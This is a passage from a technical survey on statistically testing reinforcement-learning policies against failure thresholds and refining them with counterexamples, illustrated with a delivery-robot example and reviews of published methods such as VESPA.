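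At 95% confidence, N is roughly 3/δ, so a threshold ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only a little more than doubles the number. A delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day could finish the test for δ = 0.01 in six days, but the test for δ = 0.000001 would take it 164 years.

If the designer allows up to k failures, the chance of wrongly accepting a policy is the probability that a policy exactly at the threshold fails k times or fewer:

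β = Σ C(N, i) · δ^i · (1 − δ)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use this version with about 10,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁷.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, that they come from the same mix of start states and conditions as real use, and that the policy doesn't change during the test. Suppose a simulator reuses its random seeds, so that 300 trips consist of 30 batches of ten nearly identical trips. The designer then has evidence from about 30 runs, which supports a bound of 0.095 instead of 0.01. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives more cautious claims for cases where independence is in doubt.

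The bound also applies to the failure probability averaged over start states, so a designer who wants a bound for every loading dock has to test each dock separately.

### Good policies that fail the test

The delivery robot's slow policy has a failure probability of 0.001, so it completes 299 trips without a collision with probability 0.999^299, or about 74%. The failure-free rule therefore rejects this sound policy in roughly one test in four. The fast policy, with a failure probability of 0.02, passes with probability 0.98^299, or about 0.2%, so the rule is much less likely to accept this unsafe policy than to reject the sound one.

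However, the designer would have to see at least seven collisions in 299 trips to show, at 95% confidence, that the policy exceeds the threshold. One to six collisions would be inconclusive.

A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good policies. In the table below, every test has β = 0.05 at δ = 0.01. The middle policy is a hypothetical version of the fast one that slows down in crowds and fails with probability 0.005.

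| Failures allowed | Trips needed | Slow policy (0.001) passes | Middle policy (0.005) passes | Fast policy (0.02) passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,693 | Over 99.9% | 77% | Under 0.001% |

For the slow policy, 174 extra trips cut the chance of false rejection from 26% to 8%. The middle policy has half the failure probability the threshold allows, yet the test still fails to accept it about a quarter of the time after 1,693 trips. A designer who expects to test policies near the threshold should plan for long tests or train for a lower failure probability.

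The designer has to choose N and k before the test begins. Someone who plans for 299 trips, sees one collision and then extends the test to 473 trips gives the policy two chances to pass. A policy exactly at the threshold would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. With no limit on extensions, it would eventually pass.

### What repeated refinement does to the confidence

Refinement creates a similar problem on a larger scale. A team tests a policy, sees a failure, retrains and tests again until some version passes. Suppose the team produces twenty candidates, each exactly at the threshold, and tests each one independently at 95% confidence. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The team would then report 95% confidence that the passing candidate is better than the threshold, although none of the twenty is.

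Repeated testing is much more likely to let through a policy slightly above the threshold than one far above it. If all twenty candidates had a failure probability of 0.015, the chance that at least one passes all 299 trips would be about 20%, and at 0.02 it would be under 5%.

At minimum, engineers need new test runs each time they retrain the policy. If they study the collisions in 299 simulated trips, retrain, and replay the same trips, they learn only whether the new policy handles those trips. New runs make the test independent of the retraining, but twenty attempts still make it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by luck.

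To correct for repeated attempts, the team can divide β among them. With a total of 0.05 and twenty attempts, each attempt gets 0.0025 and needs 597 failure-free trips instead of 299. A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can give the first one half of β, the second a quarter, and so on. The first test then takes 368 trips, the fifth 643 and the tenth 988, since each halving of β adds about 69 trips. Comparing candidates informally during development and formally testing only the final choice often takes less testing. A single test of a policy chosen beforehand needs no correction, as long as the team runs no further formal tests.

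Sequential tests stay valid even if the designer looks at the results early. The classic one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, keeps a running score. To distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01, the designer starts the score at 1, then multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after each safe trip and by 0.001/0.01 (0.1) after each collision. The designer accepts the policy if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/20.

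The reasoning is the same as for the gambler in the section on certificates. If the true failure probability is 0.01 or more, the score doesn't rise on average, so its chance of ever climbing from 1 to 20 is at most 1 in 20. A policy with no collisions passes after 332 trips, and each collision adds about 254 more. The slow policy needs about 445 trips on average. The test usually rejects the fast policy at its second collision, which comes after 100 trips on average. The designer can check the score after every trip without weakening the guarantee, but each new candidate still uses up part of β.

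### Training on the states in doubt

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs both to guide refinement and to test the result. They first train a policy in the ordinary way for 100,000 episodes. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress the images the agent sees into short lists of numbers and to reconstruct images from them. From 1,000 sampled runs, they then fit two barrier functions on the compressed states. One marks a cautious safe region that grows from the start states. The other starts with nearly all states and shrinks to a generous estimate of the safe region.

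Prashant and Easwaran train the policy for another 100,000 episodes from start states that tend to lead to the doubtful states between the two boundaries, then compute new bounds. They tested this method on CartPole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, with a confidence parameter of 0.001. The table compares it with some of the alternatives they tested, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

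| Further training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Doubtful states | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.96 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Noise added to the environment | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.95 |

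Ordinary training for the same number of episodes barely narrowed the bounds, so the choice of states seems to matter. The advantage is much smaller over curriculum adversarial training, which trains the agent against increasingly difficult disturbances. The figures are averages over random seeds, with no measure of spread.

At δ = 0.2, the extra training would change the verdict for Ant from undecided to accepted. At δ = 0.05, the reported bounds would rule out every policy in the table. However, the formula for the lower bounds comes from a theorem that limits the violation probability from above, so it isn't clear that these bounds could justify a rejection.

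These bounds are much looser than 1,000 runs can support. If no runs had failed, the failure-free rule would give a bound of 0.007 at the same confidence. The reported bounds are higher because some runs failed and because the formula allows for fitting the barrier's parameters. A designer who only wants the overall failure probability can probably get a tighter bound by counting failures and using the binomial formula. The barriers are more useful for showing where the policy needs work.

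Prashant and Easwaran also assume that, from each start state, runs in training are representative of runs in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, which is hard to accept because their introduction lists a mismatch between training and deployment among the reasons safety guarantees are loose. Even if the assumption holds, the mix of start states can change. Suppose the delivery robot's failure probability is 0.001 when the hall is quiet and 0.04 when it is crowded. If the hall is crowded on 10% of test trips, the average is 0.0049, and the policy meets δ = 0.01. If it is crowded on half the trips in deployment, the average is 0.0205. Running more tests with the original mix would only measure 0.0049 more precisely.

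The designer can allow for some of this in advance. If no start condition is more than c times as common in use as in testing, and the robot behaves the same way from each one in both settings, the failure probability in use is at most c times the tested bound. Crowds are five times as common here, so a policy with a tested bound of 0.002 would still meet the threshold.

### Simulating rare failures more often

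When failures are rare, nearly all ordinary test runs end without one. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a person steps in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 1,000, and the robot fails to stop in a tenth of those cases. The failure probability is then 0.0001. The designer simulates 1,000 trips in which a person steps out half the time, and sees about 50 collisions. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need about half a million trips to be as precise.

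The cross-entropy method finds suitable conditions automatically. It simulates a batch of runs, picks the ones that came closest to failure, makes their conditions more likely, and repeats.

The savings depend on what the designer knows. If people actually step out on three trips in 1,000, the estimate is a third of the true value, however many trips the designer simulates. Causes the designer did not foresee are a bigger problem. Suppose the robot also crashes on 2 trips in 10,000 because it misreads a shiny floor, whether or not anyone steps out. The 500 trips on which nobody steps out would probably include no such crash, and the designer would report a crash rate of 0.0001 when the true rate is about 0.0003. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that accelerated methods of this type have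 been used to test complete autonomous vehicles, but typically require validated simulation models or similarly detailed information.

### Why testing alone can't reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument that tests cannot establish very small failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical aircraft requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that barely meets it fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

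They also considered whether engineers could shorten the process by fixing each fault as it appears, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolating. In one of the six programs they examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. A team that extrapolates the failure rate of successive retrained policies has the same problem, and less reason to expect a smooth trend.

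The argument has an exception for slow systems. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second, so a ten-hour mission contains at least 360,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 1.3 years for a controller that makes one decision a day, if each decision takes a tenth of a second to test. They regard this as optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computation per decision. Even so, a policy that sets a daily drug dose is much easier to test in bulk than one that flies a drone, if the simulated patients are realistic.

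Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how well a long failure-free period predicts future reliability. For an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀ / (t + t₀). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is therefore 50%.

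They also documented diminishing returns from repairs. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. It took nearly twelve times as much testing to make the system less than four times as reliable, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rest are harder to find. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long period without failures.

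Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They added that doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether each run counts as a failure, had become more important. Missing one collision in a hundred has little effect on a bound of 0.01, but if the program misses every collision with a glass door, millions of runs will not reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical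 in all.

### Starting from evidence that already exists

Bayesian methods combine the test results with a prior, which describes what the assessor believed about the failure probability beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n runs with f failures, the average of the updated distribution is (f + 1)/(n + 2). This average shouldn't serve as an upper bound on the failure probability. It falls to 0.01 after only 98 failure-free runs, and a policy with a true failure probability of 0.02 has a 14% chance of completing those runs without a failure.

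A uniform prior also ignores whatever the designer already knows. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most g". Many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. After N failure-free runs, the confidence that the failure probability is at most δ is at least

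θ(1 − g)^N / [θ(1 − g)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)^N],

where θ is the prior confidence in g, and g is below δ.

For the delivery robot with g = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, reaching 95% confidence takes 83 failure-free trips if θ is 0.9, and 569 if θ is 0.1. The ordinary rule gives 299 in both cases. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. According to a well-known RAND Corporation study, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that its fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers. Under the conservative method, the distance is 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if only 10% sure.

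A proof on an imperfect model can supply the prior confidence, discounted for the chance that the model is wrong, and test runs on the real machine can supply the rest. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that when the target is far beyond what anyone can test, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, which needs evidence of its own.

The benefit of the strong prior can disappear after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one fatality, supporting a claim of about 4 fatalities per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with the strong prior, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform one. Salako and Muhammad show that the level of detail in the failure record also matters, using a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. If the assessor knows only that one failure occurred, further failure-free operation can restore confidence.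 If the assessor also knows the type of failure, confidence can drop to zero and never recover, because the assessor's limited prior knowledge leaves open the possibility that a sufficiently reliable monitor would never fail in that way. The less detailed record gives the more optimistic answer, even though both calculations are meant to be conservative. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum rate above zero, however small, for each type of failure.

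Cloete and colleagues point out that a sampled guarantee, like a proof, doesn't transfer directly when the policy changes. The old policy's test results may still be useful evidence, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new testing would then be needed. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough for the claim about human drivers, and engineers then release version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. B can need more miles than A did because A had strong prior evidence that it met its engineering goal, whereas the case for B rests on the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A. A team that retrains a policy after a failed test can avoid a great deal of testing if it can show that the change did no harm, but this is difficult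 to show for a neural network.

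## How a policy that fails the threshold is corrected

Once the evidence shows that a policy exceeds its threshold, the designer has to change how it behaves. Retraining from scratch with a heavier penalty for collisions is one option, but it is slow and there is no particular reason to expect the new policy to pass. Counterexample-guided refinement uses the failures that the verifier found to direct further training. It works as a loop:

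1. Verify the policy.
2. If it exceeds the threshold, extract a counterexample, meaning the states or runs that lead to failure.
3. Train the policy further on situations taken from the counterexample.
4. Verify the changed policy, and repeat until it meets δ or the budget runs out.

The delivery robot's fast policy fails on 2% of trips, which exceeds the threshold δ = 0.01. If three quarters of its collisions happen at a blind corner, the corner contributes 0.015 to the failure probability and the rest of the route contributes 0.005. Further training that teaches the robot to brake before the corner and prevents 80% of the collisions there would lower the failure probability to 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.008, and the loop could stop. The robot would still take the direct route, so it would probably lose much less than the 4 units of reward it would lose by switching to the slow policy. At δ = 0.001,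 the loop would have to continue and reduce the collisions elsewhere, which are more scattered and harder to find.

### Finding the states to retrain on

VESPA, König and colleagues' method, is a recent and well-documented version of this loop. Its policies are decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree tests one variable at a time, for example whether the pole's angle is above 0.05, and each sequence of results ends in a leaf that specifies an action. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of states in which the policy always takes the same action.

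This makes it much easier to follow the policy over many steps. The verifier starts with a box that contains every start state and cuts it along the tree's boundaries into pieces with one action each. It calculates where each piece's action leads, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats this for the next step. To save memory, it drops any box that lies inside another box with the same action. If no box leaves the safe region within 200 steps, the policy passes. Otherwise, the verifier reports how many steps it could prove safe before the first violation.

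The violating box itself is useless for training because by then the pole has already fallen too far. The verifier therefore records the actions that led to each box and reverses them one at a time to find a region of earlier states from which the policy went on to fail. For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, it goes back 10 steps, which König and colleagues chose after also trying 2, 6 and 14. For the delivery robot, this would mean starting training a few seconds before the corner, while there is still time to brake.

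In the other benchmark, MountainCarContinuous, an underpowered car starts in a valley and counts as "safe" if it reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. A car that misses this limit may have gone wrong on its first move, so the verifier traces these failures back all 200 steps to the start positions.

VESPA then trains the policy for another 100,000 steps. Half of the training episodes begin in the counterexample regions and half in ordinary start states. Each counterexample region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size, so the policy trains as much on failures it would almost never encounter in ordinary training as on common ones. An episode that begins partway through a run lasts only for the remaining steps. The original training took 50 million steps on CartPole, so the eleven rounds that König and colleagues allowed add about 2%. On MountainCar it took 1 million steps, so five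 rounds add 50%.

Such regions are harder to compute for neural networks. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that map all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while approximate ones found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. These maps cover single decisions, not whole runs. Besides their use in retraining, they let a designer who knows how often the policy will enter the unsafe region estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a threshold above zero.

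### Deciding whether to keep a retrained policy

Further training can make a policy worse, so König and colleagues verify every candidate before they adopt it. On CartPole, a candidate replaces the current policy if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. On MountainCar, they divide the start positions into 16,384 small regions, and a candidate must pass from all of these regions or from a larger share of them than before. If it does neither, they discard it and train the current policy again with a different random seed. The verified result therefore can't get worse from one round to the next.

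The loop ends when a policy passes or the rounds run out. On CartPole, it also ends if the verifier runs out of memory after getting further than it did with the current policy.

This rule does not depend on reward. On CartPole, a candidate that ties with the current policy on verified steps still replaces it, even if the candidate earns far less reward. A designer who cares about task performance could easily add a minimum reward to the acceptance test, and given the CartPole results below, I expect most would want one.

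### How much the counterexamples helped

To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, König and colleagues also ran the loop with every training episode beginning in an ordinary start state. Everything else stayed the same, including the rule for accepting candidates. The table shows averages over 48 runs on CartPole, where the highest possible return is 500.

| Rounds | Verified steps, with counterexamples | Return | Verified steps, without | Return |
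|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 496 | 63.8 | 496 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 459 | 70.7 | 487 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 445 | 74.5 | 473 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 429 | 79.8 | 468 |
| 10 | 92.7 | 423 | 85.1 | 477 |

Two rounds with counterexamples achieve as much as ten without them. No run reached the full 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the true figures may be higher than those in the table.

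The loop without counterexamples gained 21 steps, about three quarters of the gain with them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training a bit more and keeping only the candidates that verify at least as well. The comparison slightly favors the loop without counterexamples, though, because only 26 of its runs hit the memory limit.

The average return fell from 496 to 423, but the median final return was 492, because most policies lost very little while a minority lost a great deal. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, since the loop without counterexamples had the same limit and lost only 19 points on average. Starting half the episodes in states close to failure, or the shorter episodes that result, probably contributed.

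The MountainCar results are better. These are averages over 60 runs.

| Rounds | Start regions verified, with counterexamples | Runs that pass | Return | Start regions verified, without | Runs that pass | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7% | 0 | 84 | 55.7% | 0 | 84 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 20 | 80 | 85.9% | 13 | 82 |
| 2 | 94.5% | 36 | 89 | 92.8% | 23 | 88 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 45 | 91 | 96.5% | 32 | 90 |
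| 4 | 99.0% | 49 | 91 | 97.8% | 39 | 90 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 53 | 92 | 99.2% | 46 | 92 |

After five rounds, 53 of the 60 runs had produced a policy with a complete proof, compared with 46 without counterexamples. The return rose as well, probably because the reward and the requirement both favour reaching the hilltop quickly. For the delivery robot, the safer behaviour is slower, and these results provide little evidence about tasks of that kind. The 60 runs also come from only six trained policies, each refined several times with different random seeds and in two versions of the tree that behave identically.

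### Whether the failures were real

Because VESPA's verifier over-approximates the reachable states, some of its counterexamples might be states that the policy never reaches. König and colleagues checked this on MountainCar with a coarser division into regions, simulating 1,024 episodes from each of 2,737 start regions that had no proof. In 98.6% of these regions, at least one simulated car arrived too late.

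The evidence for CartPole is less reassuring. The median error in a single step is at most 0.02% of a box's width, but the error builds up. A box that barely overlaps a neighbouring leaf gets an extra piece with a different action, and the verifier has to follow that piece from then on. König and colleagues split the start states that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes, and in 16 of 21 cases all 16 boxes stayed safe for longer than before. The number of verified steps therefore depends partly on the verifier's precision. König and colleagues argue that the counterexamples can't have been too inaccurate, because training on them helped. That seems right, but splitting the start states is a form of analysis refinement, and a designer with an open verdict should try it before changing the policy.

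False counterexamples may be a bigger problem for policies with memory, which choose actions based on what they have observed so far. Marzari and colleagues point out that verifiers for these policies tend to include in their analysis memory contents that no real history could produce.

### Earlier versions of the loop

VESPA needs an exact model of the environment. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) describes a loop that needs only a simulator. The loop searches for failures by varying conditions such as the start state, the length of the pole and the force applied to the cart. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how close each simulated run came to violating the requirement, then uses it to choose the conditions for the next run. After finding a failure, the loop removes that part of the search space to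 avoid finding the same failure again.

Any failure within 200 simulated runs triggers refinement. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta locate the first state in each failed run where the policy's choice breaks the requirement, and train a temporary second policy from the states just before it. They adjust the original policy towards the second one's actions in those states only, limiting the size of each update. Refinement can stop when another 200 runs produce no failures.

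The table gives the number of failures that the search found for the refined policy and for three policies trained from scratch. One of the three trained with a penalty for violations, another trained only on the counterexamples, and the last trained on both ordinary runs and counterexamples.

| Task | Penalty only | Counterexamples only | Ordinary runs and counterexamples | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
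| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The 89 failures given for the refined pendulum policy contradict the paper's text, which reports none for any refined policy, so one of the two must be a mistake. On the walker, refinement succeeded, while full retraining left 41 failures. Refinement also took 2.8 million training steps, compared with 8 million for retraining, although the 2.8 million excludes the training of the original policy.

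These counts are not failure probabilities, because the search deliberately looks for failures. For the same reason, 200 runs without a failure don't put an upper bound on the failure probability, though it is encouraging that a determined search found none. If the runs were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence that the policy fails at most 1.5% of the time. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta claim that the refined policies earn about as much reward as the originals, but their main evidence is that both visit similar states.

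In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) try to reduce failures while the agent is still learning, and they use a threshold λ above zero. They update an estimate of the agent's failure rate after each episode and, once they have at least 50 episodes, interrupt learning if the rate is more likely than not to exceed λ. They then build a simplified model from everything the agent has experienced and find in it the smallest set of transitions whose combined probability of failure is above λ. The agent practises offline on recorded moves that match this set, with a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and then returns to the real environment. The interruptions stop when the observed failure rate no longer suggests a violation.

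| Task | λ | Safe episodes, ordinary learning | Safe episodes, with counterexamples | Reward, ordinary learning | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 0.2 | 29.9% | 57.2% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 0.35 | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid grid | 0.2 | 54.8% | 68.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 0.2 | 68.1% | 77.5% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Ji and Filieri summarise this as an average relative safety improvement of 40.3%. The discrete grid pulls up that average with a rise of 91%, compared with 14% to 31% on the other tasks. Reward rose slightly on three tasks and fell on the Mars rover. None of the safe rates reaches its target, which would be 65% for the frozen lake and 80% for the others. However, the rates appear to include every episode since the start of training, when the agent was untrained, so they don't show whether the final policies meet λ.

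To remove a counterexample (a start state that leads to failure), the training algorithm must calculate how a small change to the neural policy would affect an entire run, which is slow and numerically unstable over hundreds of repeated decisions. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes training a second network, a safety critic, to predict from the start state how close the run will come to failing. When a counterexample is found, the algorithm corrects the critic until it correctly predicts the known failures, then adjusts the policy until the critic predicts that those start states are safe, and then checks whether they are. It stops when none of the known start states leads to failure and a new search finds no more that do. The paper reports no experiments, so the algorithm's effect on safety and reward is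 unknown.

### Forgetting, and why each new policy needs its own verdict

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to handle a blind corner also changes what it does in an open hall. If it practises only at the corner, it may lose skills it had before, which researchers call forgetting. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta trained some policies only on counterexamples. On the walker, the search found 145 failures for such a policy, compared with 45 for the one trained with a penalty, and many of the 145 were failures that the original policy had not had. These policies had not forgotten the ordinary situations, because they never learned them, but a policy that practised only its failures for long enough might end up much the same. On the cart-pole and the lander, training only on counterexamples worked better than training with the penalty.

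VESPA mixes in ordinary start states for this reason, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta limit the size of each update, but neither precaution is a guarantee. In a decision tree, moving one boundary near the top can send states to different leaves, and so to different actions, including states far from the ones the training targeted. Even a change that affects only the intended states can create new failures, because it alters which states the robot reaches next. A robot that brakes before the corner enters the hall two seconds later and may meet people it would not have met before.

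The result of checking the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one, so Ji and Filieri restart their statistical test after every round of offline practice. A designer who relies on sampled runs must also correct for the repeated testing.

### When the loop fails to end

The loop that removes a policy's failures is not guaranteed to make the policy steadily safer until no failures remain. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) shows that it can fail to do so even for an extremely simple model.

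Their model has one adjustable number, θ, and outputs θ − x for an input x. The output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair should choose the θ closest to zero that meets this requirement, which is θ = 1. If the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, it starts with x = 1, the repair sets θ = 1, and the loop ends after one correction.

However, many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Starting from θ = 0, such a verifier might return x = 1/6, and the repair would set θ = 1/6. The next counterexamples might be 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, with θ set to each in turn. If the sequence continues, it approaches 1/2 without reaching it, so θ never gets halfway to the right answer even though each repair removes a genuine failure.

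Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for some simple models, such as linear regression and single neurons, if the verifier returns the worst counterexample. They prove that it may never end for neural networks with an unlimited range of inputs, but leave the question open for neural networks with a limited range, the case that matters most in practice. They also prove that if the loop does end, the resulting repair is at least as good as any small variation on it.

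In their experiments, stopping at the first counterexample caused no practical problems. On aircraft control and image recognition networks, using worst-case counterexamples often reduced the number of repairs, but finding them took so long that the simpler verifier, which stops at the first counterexample, usually finished sooner. These requirements applied to single outputs, though, and fixing one decision may be easier than fixing a 200-step run.

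The safety critic can cause another kind of endless loop. After the first repair, the Boetius and Leue algorithm updates the critic using only the start states from which the new policy fails. The critic may then become inaccurate on the start states from which the original policy failed, and the policy can return to its original weights because the critic no longer penalizes them. Boetius and Leue address this by keeping the old failures in the critic's training data.

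Sometimes the loop can't end because the threshold and the reward are incompatible. Ji and Filieri prove that their method eventually finds a policy that both earns the highest possible reward and meets λ, if one exists. If the delivery robot's fast policy earns the most reward, no such policy exists at a threshold of 0.01, because the fast policy fails 2% of the time. Ordinary learning would keep pulling the robot towards the direct route, and the offline practice would keep pushing it away. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the agent's preferences would oscillate in this situation. The designer would have to relax the threshold or decide whether reward or safety takes priority. Training methods that treat the threshold as a fixed constraint avoid this particular conflict, because they look for the best policy among those that meet it.

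Baheri (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement*, presents a theorem that a similar loop converges to a safe policy. The proof assumes that each refinement leaves the policy at least as safe as before, but forgetting can make it less safe. Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. If safety requires a score of at least 0, the score could rise from −1 to −0.6 to −0.5 and then level off at −0.4. VESPA enforces the assumption by discarding candidates that do worse in verification, yet 7 of its 60 MountainCar runs had still not passed when the rounds ran out. Baheri recommends formal verification after the loop ends, which would catch a policy that is still unsafe.

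A designer needs a limit on the number of correction rounds and a plan for what to do if no policy meets the threshold by then. The designer might fall back on the slow policy, restrict the start states, or reconsider whether the task is feasible at that threshold. Without a plan, the designer may be tempted to accept the last candidate because it came close.

### Would a looser threshold have been enough?

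None of these studies compared the same loop at several thresholds. VESPA, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, and Boetius and Leue all aim for no failures. Ji and Filieri allow some, but they set λ once for each task, based on how unpredictable the task is. The published results still permit some rough inferences.

On MountainCar, all start regions have the same width, so if start positions are equally likely, the share of regions without a proof is an upper bound on the probability that the car arrives late. With counterexamples, the average bound was 0.055 after two rounds, 0.02 after three and 0.01 after four. A designer with δ = 0.05 could therefore often have stopped after two or three rounds instead of continuing to a complete proof. Stopping early would have saved computation but not earned more reward, since the average return was 89 after two rounds, 91 after three and 92 after five. Runs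 varied considerably, so these averages are only a guide.

On CartPole, a looser threshold could have made refinement unnecessary for at least one policy. König and colleagues simulated a tree policy with near-maximal return from 100 million random start states, and it failed within 200 steps from only 12 of them. With 95% confidence, its average failure probability is therefore at most about 0.0000002, so it would pass even at δ = 0.000001. An ordinary evaluation of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have shown no failures. König and colleagues still count the policy as unsafe. It would also fail a threshold applied to each start state separately, because it fails every time from those 12 states. If the start state is random, refining this policy would risk a loss of return to remove a failure that occurs about once in eight million runs.

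Ji and Filieri came closest to testing this directly when they varied how strong the evidence of a violation had to be before they interrupted learning. On the frozen lake, with the longest interval between checks, requiring odds of 10 to 1 instead of even odds lowered the share of safe episodes from 42.0% to 36.8%. The reward also fell, from 0.66 to 0.52, so tolerating more failures did not improve performance. They warn, however, that if very weak evidence is enough to interrupt learning, the agent may stay in places it knows to be safe and never reach the goal.

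## What a stricter threshold costs in performance

Lowering δ rules out some policies, and the best of those that remain may earn less. Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π per run and F(π) for its failure probability. The designer's problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to F(π) ≤ δ.

Plotting the highest attainable reward against δ gives the safety-performance frontier.

### The delivery robot's frontier

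The robot's fast policy earns 10 per trip and fails with probability 0.02, while its slow policy earns 6 and fails with probability 0.001. Suppose that these are the only two options, and that the robot must make every trip. If it takes the fast route on a randomly chosen fraction x of trips, then

F = 0.02x + 0.001(1 − x) = 0.001 + 0.019x

R = 10x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 4x.

At δ = 0.01, the largest x that meets the threshold is 0.009/0.019 = 9/19, or about 47%. The robot then earns 6 + 4 × 9/19 = 7.89 per trip.

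| Threshold δ | Share of fast trips | Best reward, random mix | Best reward, one fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | No policy qualifies | – | – |
| 0.001 | 0% | 6.00 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 21% | 6.84 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 7.89 | 6 |
| 0.015 | 74% | 8.95 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 10.00 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 10.00 | 10 |

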